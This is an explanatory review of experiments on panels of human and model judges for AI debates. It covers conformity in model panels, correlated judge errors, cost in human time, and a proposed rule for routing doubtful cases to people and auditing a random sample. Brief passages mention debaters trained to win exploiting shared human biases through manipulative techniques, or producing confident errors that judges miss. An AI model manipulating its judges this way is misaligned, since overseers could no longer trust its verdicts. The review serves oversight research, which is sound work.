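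### One person with two models

In each mixed panel, one person discussed the debate with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model argued for one of the two answers, and the researchers did not tell the person who the other speakers were. Of 105 people, 57 were right before the discussion and 60 afterward, an increase that could easily be chance. Confidence rose again, from 71 to 76.

Carro and colleagues had told one model to hold the true general belief and the other the false one, so the discussion was more like a second debate, and the person did not get two independent opinions. We can therefore learn little from it about a panel in which two models and a person each give their own verdict.

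Carro and colleagues cite two studies that are more favorable to combining people's and models' answers, though neither used debates. *Wisdom from diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) found that mixed crowds of 2 to 16 members did better than crowds made up only of people or only of models. It attributes this to the models' greater individual accuracy and the greater variety in people's answers. In the other study, by Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate after the models were given the median human forecast.

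### Model panels and conformity

Carro and colleagues ran many more panels made up only of models. They prompted each judge to hold a true or false general belief, then compared panels where most judges held the true belief with panels where most held the false one. The average accuracy of identical judges is therefore close to 50% by design and doesn't show how accurate models would be with their own beliefs.

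Enlarging a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three judges to seven made no significant difference to its final accuracy. A simple vote was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven. Accuracy depended mostly on which belief the researchers had given the majority. With three judges, the vote was right 95% of the time if most had the true belief, but only 12% if most had the false one.

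Requiring three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Much of this drop may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong in the 4.1% of cases where it failed to agree. A supervisor could have sent those cases to a person instead.

Discussion without forced agreement significantly improved accuracy only in seven-judge panels with varied members, from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion (p = .006). These panels drew on five models, and each judge had a persona with a randomly chosen religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status. Varied panels of three went from 59.5% to 63.1%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Because the models and personas changed together, we can't tell which of them helped. The researchers also didn't test a vote among varied judges, which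 might have been as accurate as a discussion while using less computation.

In panels of identical models, discussion mostly moved judges toward the majority's answer. In panels of three, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

The table shows how often outnumbered judges changed sides, depending on whether the researchers had given them the true or the false belief.

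| Panel | Held the true belief and gave up the right answer | Held the false belief and adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones when identical judges talk to one another. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in panels of three identical judges was not statistically significant. There is much stronger evidence that judges follow the majority, and that panels of seven behave differently when their members differ from one another.

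Following a majority is reasonable if its members reached their views independently. Suppose a judge is 80% sure (odds of 4:1) that the flood closed the footbridge, but two colleagues, who are each right 70% of the time, both say it was the budget. If they decided independently, each verdict multiplies the odds on the flood by 3/7. The judge's confidence in the flood falls to 42%, so the judge should switch. If one colleague is a copy of the other and always makes the same mistakes, their two verdicts count as one. Confidence in the flood then falls only to 63%, and the judge should stay with it. A model that treats copies as independent will switch to the majority's answer too often.

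### How much judges' errors overlap

Several measurements from 2026 show how far the models on a panel are from judging independently of one another. These measurements come from ordinary judging tasks, such as picking the better of two replies, not from debates.

Errors overlap most when one model judges repeatedly. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 among those from MiniMax models. On the pairs built to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The beta-binomial model predicted such results to within 2 percentage points, while a calculation that assumed the votes were independent was typically off by 8 or 9.

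Using different models reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten models. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Even a unanimous verdict from the ten is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used for training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining a model does not make it an independent judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even smaller number, about 2.2 independent votes from nine judges, with almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. Weighting the votes differently could not make up for the loss.

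Nobody seems to have measured the same correlation among people judging AI debates, but their pooled verdicts give some evidence of it. If six independent judges were each right 88% of the time, a majority vote with ties settled by coin toss would be right almost 99% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, it would be right about 94% of the time. Khan and colleagues' confidence-weighted votes were right 95% to 98% of the time, which suggests that people's errors overlapped less than those of the ten models.

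That comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because their votes were weighted by confidence, which can itself raise accuracy, and each person had read a different debate, which would make their errors less alike. In Carro and colleagues' study, the members of each group had read the same debates, and a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly the 62.8% expected from three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time. But even fairly highly correlated errors would have lowered the majority's accuracy by only a few points, far too little to detect with 72 groups.

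People also share biases that models trained to win could exploit. The manipulative techniques that Liu and colleagues tested moved people's verdicts in a consistent direction, and a larger panel would not cancel out such a shift. Selecting judges who agree with one another, as Khan and colleagues did, can also make their biases overlap more.

Researchers could settle the question by having several people and several models judge the same large set of debates, then comparing how strongly their errors correlate within each group and between the two. The correlation between people and models matters most for a mixed panel, because a less accurate judge can still improve the result by being right where the others are wrong.

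### Combining judges of a written synthesis

Judges can't vote on a synthesis as they do on a choice between two answers, because each would write a different text. They could vote on each claim instead, but the accepted claims may support a conclusion that most judges reject.

Suppose three judges consider whether the damaged pier was unsafe and whether the council could have paid for repairs. Each judge would blame the flood alone only if both answers are yes.

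| Judge | Was the pier unsafe? | Could the council pay? | Was it the flood alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A synthesis based on the majority's answer to each of the two claims would name the flood as the only cause, although two of the three judges disagree with that conclusion. A more faithful synthesis would report both claims and the judges' disagreement about them. The experiments on voting don't show how to write such a synthesis.

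### What each design costs in human time

Panels take more of people's time, which is the most expensive part of human judging. The next table compares designs for 100 debates, assuming that each person takes six minutes to read and judge a debate and that any discussion takes another six. The accuracies are estimates based on Khan and colleagues' results. In their study, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, about 65% of the total, were right 94% of the time, which implies that the rest were right 77% of the time. The estimates assume that each debate is equally hard for all judges and that, apart from this shared difficulty, judges make errors independently.

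| Design | Human time | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 hours | 88% |
| One person, who then talks to two models | 20 hours | 88%, if talking adds nothing |
| One person, plus two more if the first is less than 75% sure | 17 hours | 91% |
| Three people voting on every debate | 30 hours | 95% |
| Three people voting, then discussing | 60 hours | 95%, if discussion adds nothing |

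Adding two more judges only when the first is unsure achieves about half the benefit of a full panel for about a third of the extra time. However, it misses the first judge's confident mistakes, which a full panel would often catch. Discussion is the least worthwhile use of time, since it doubles the time needed and Carro and colleagues found no benefit from it. Their sessions also needed a coordinator, whose time is not included in the table.

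### Deciding which cases people should see

A supervisor can save more human time by letting models judge first and sending people only the doubtful cases. This works only if people are right more often than the models on those cases.

Sending doubtful cases to another model is cheaper but improves accuracy little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with models that scored texts such as essays and chatbot replies against set criteria. A fast classifier scored every text first and passed the cases it was unsure about to a language model. Even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cutoff, this was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. On the classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

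Disagreement between models also reveals fewer errors when the models tend to be wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of cases and are both wrong on 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 16% and are both wrong on 12%. A supervisor who checked only the disputed cases would then have half as many to check but would miss three times as many errors.

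A reasonable rule for a debate with two possible answers would therefore be:

1. Have two models from different developers judge the debate separately, each with the arguments in both orders, and record their confidence before they see any other verdict.
2. Accept their verdict if they agree, neither changes its answer with the order, and both are above a confidence cutoff.
3. Send every other case to a person who has not seen the models' verdicts. If that person's confidence is below a cutoff of its own, add two more people and take a confidence-weighted vote.
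4. Send people a random sample of the cases that the models would have settled alone, without telling them which cases these are.

No experiment has tested this rule as a whole. The cutoffs have to come from questions with known answers that resemble the real ones, because judges who state the same confidence can differ widely in accuracy. Human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time in Carro and colleagues' debates, compared with 94% in Khan and colleagues'.

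When Carro and colleagues gave model judges a false belief, the judges were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. After identical models discussed a debate, their confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, which is why the rule is to record confidence before discussion.

The random sample is meant to catch errors that both models make confidently, including any that a debater has learned to produce to win. If people disagree with 5 of 100 sampled verdicts, the supervisor can estimate that they would disagree with about 5% of all the verdicts the models settled alone, give or take about 4 percentage points. On questions nobody can check, this is only a rate of disagreement, and the supervisor still has to work out whether the people or the models are wrong.
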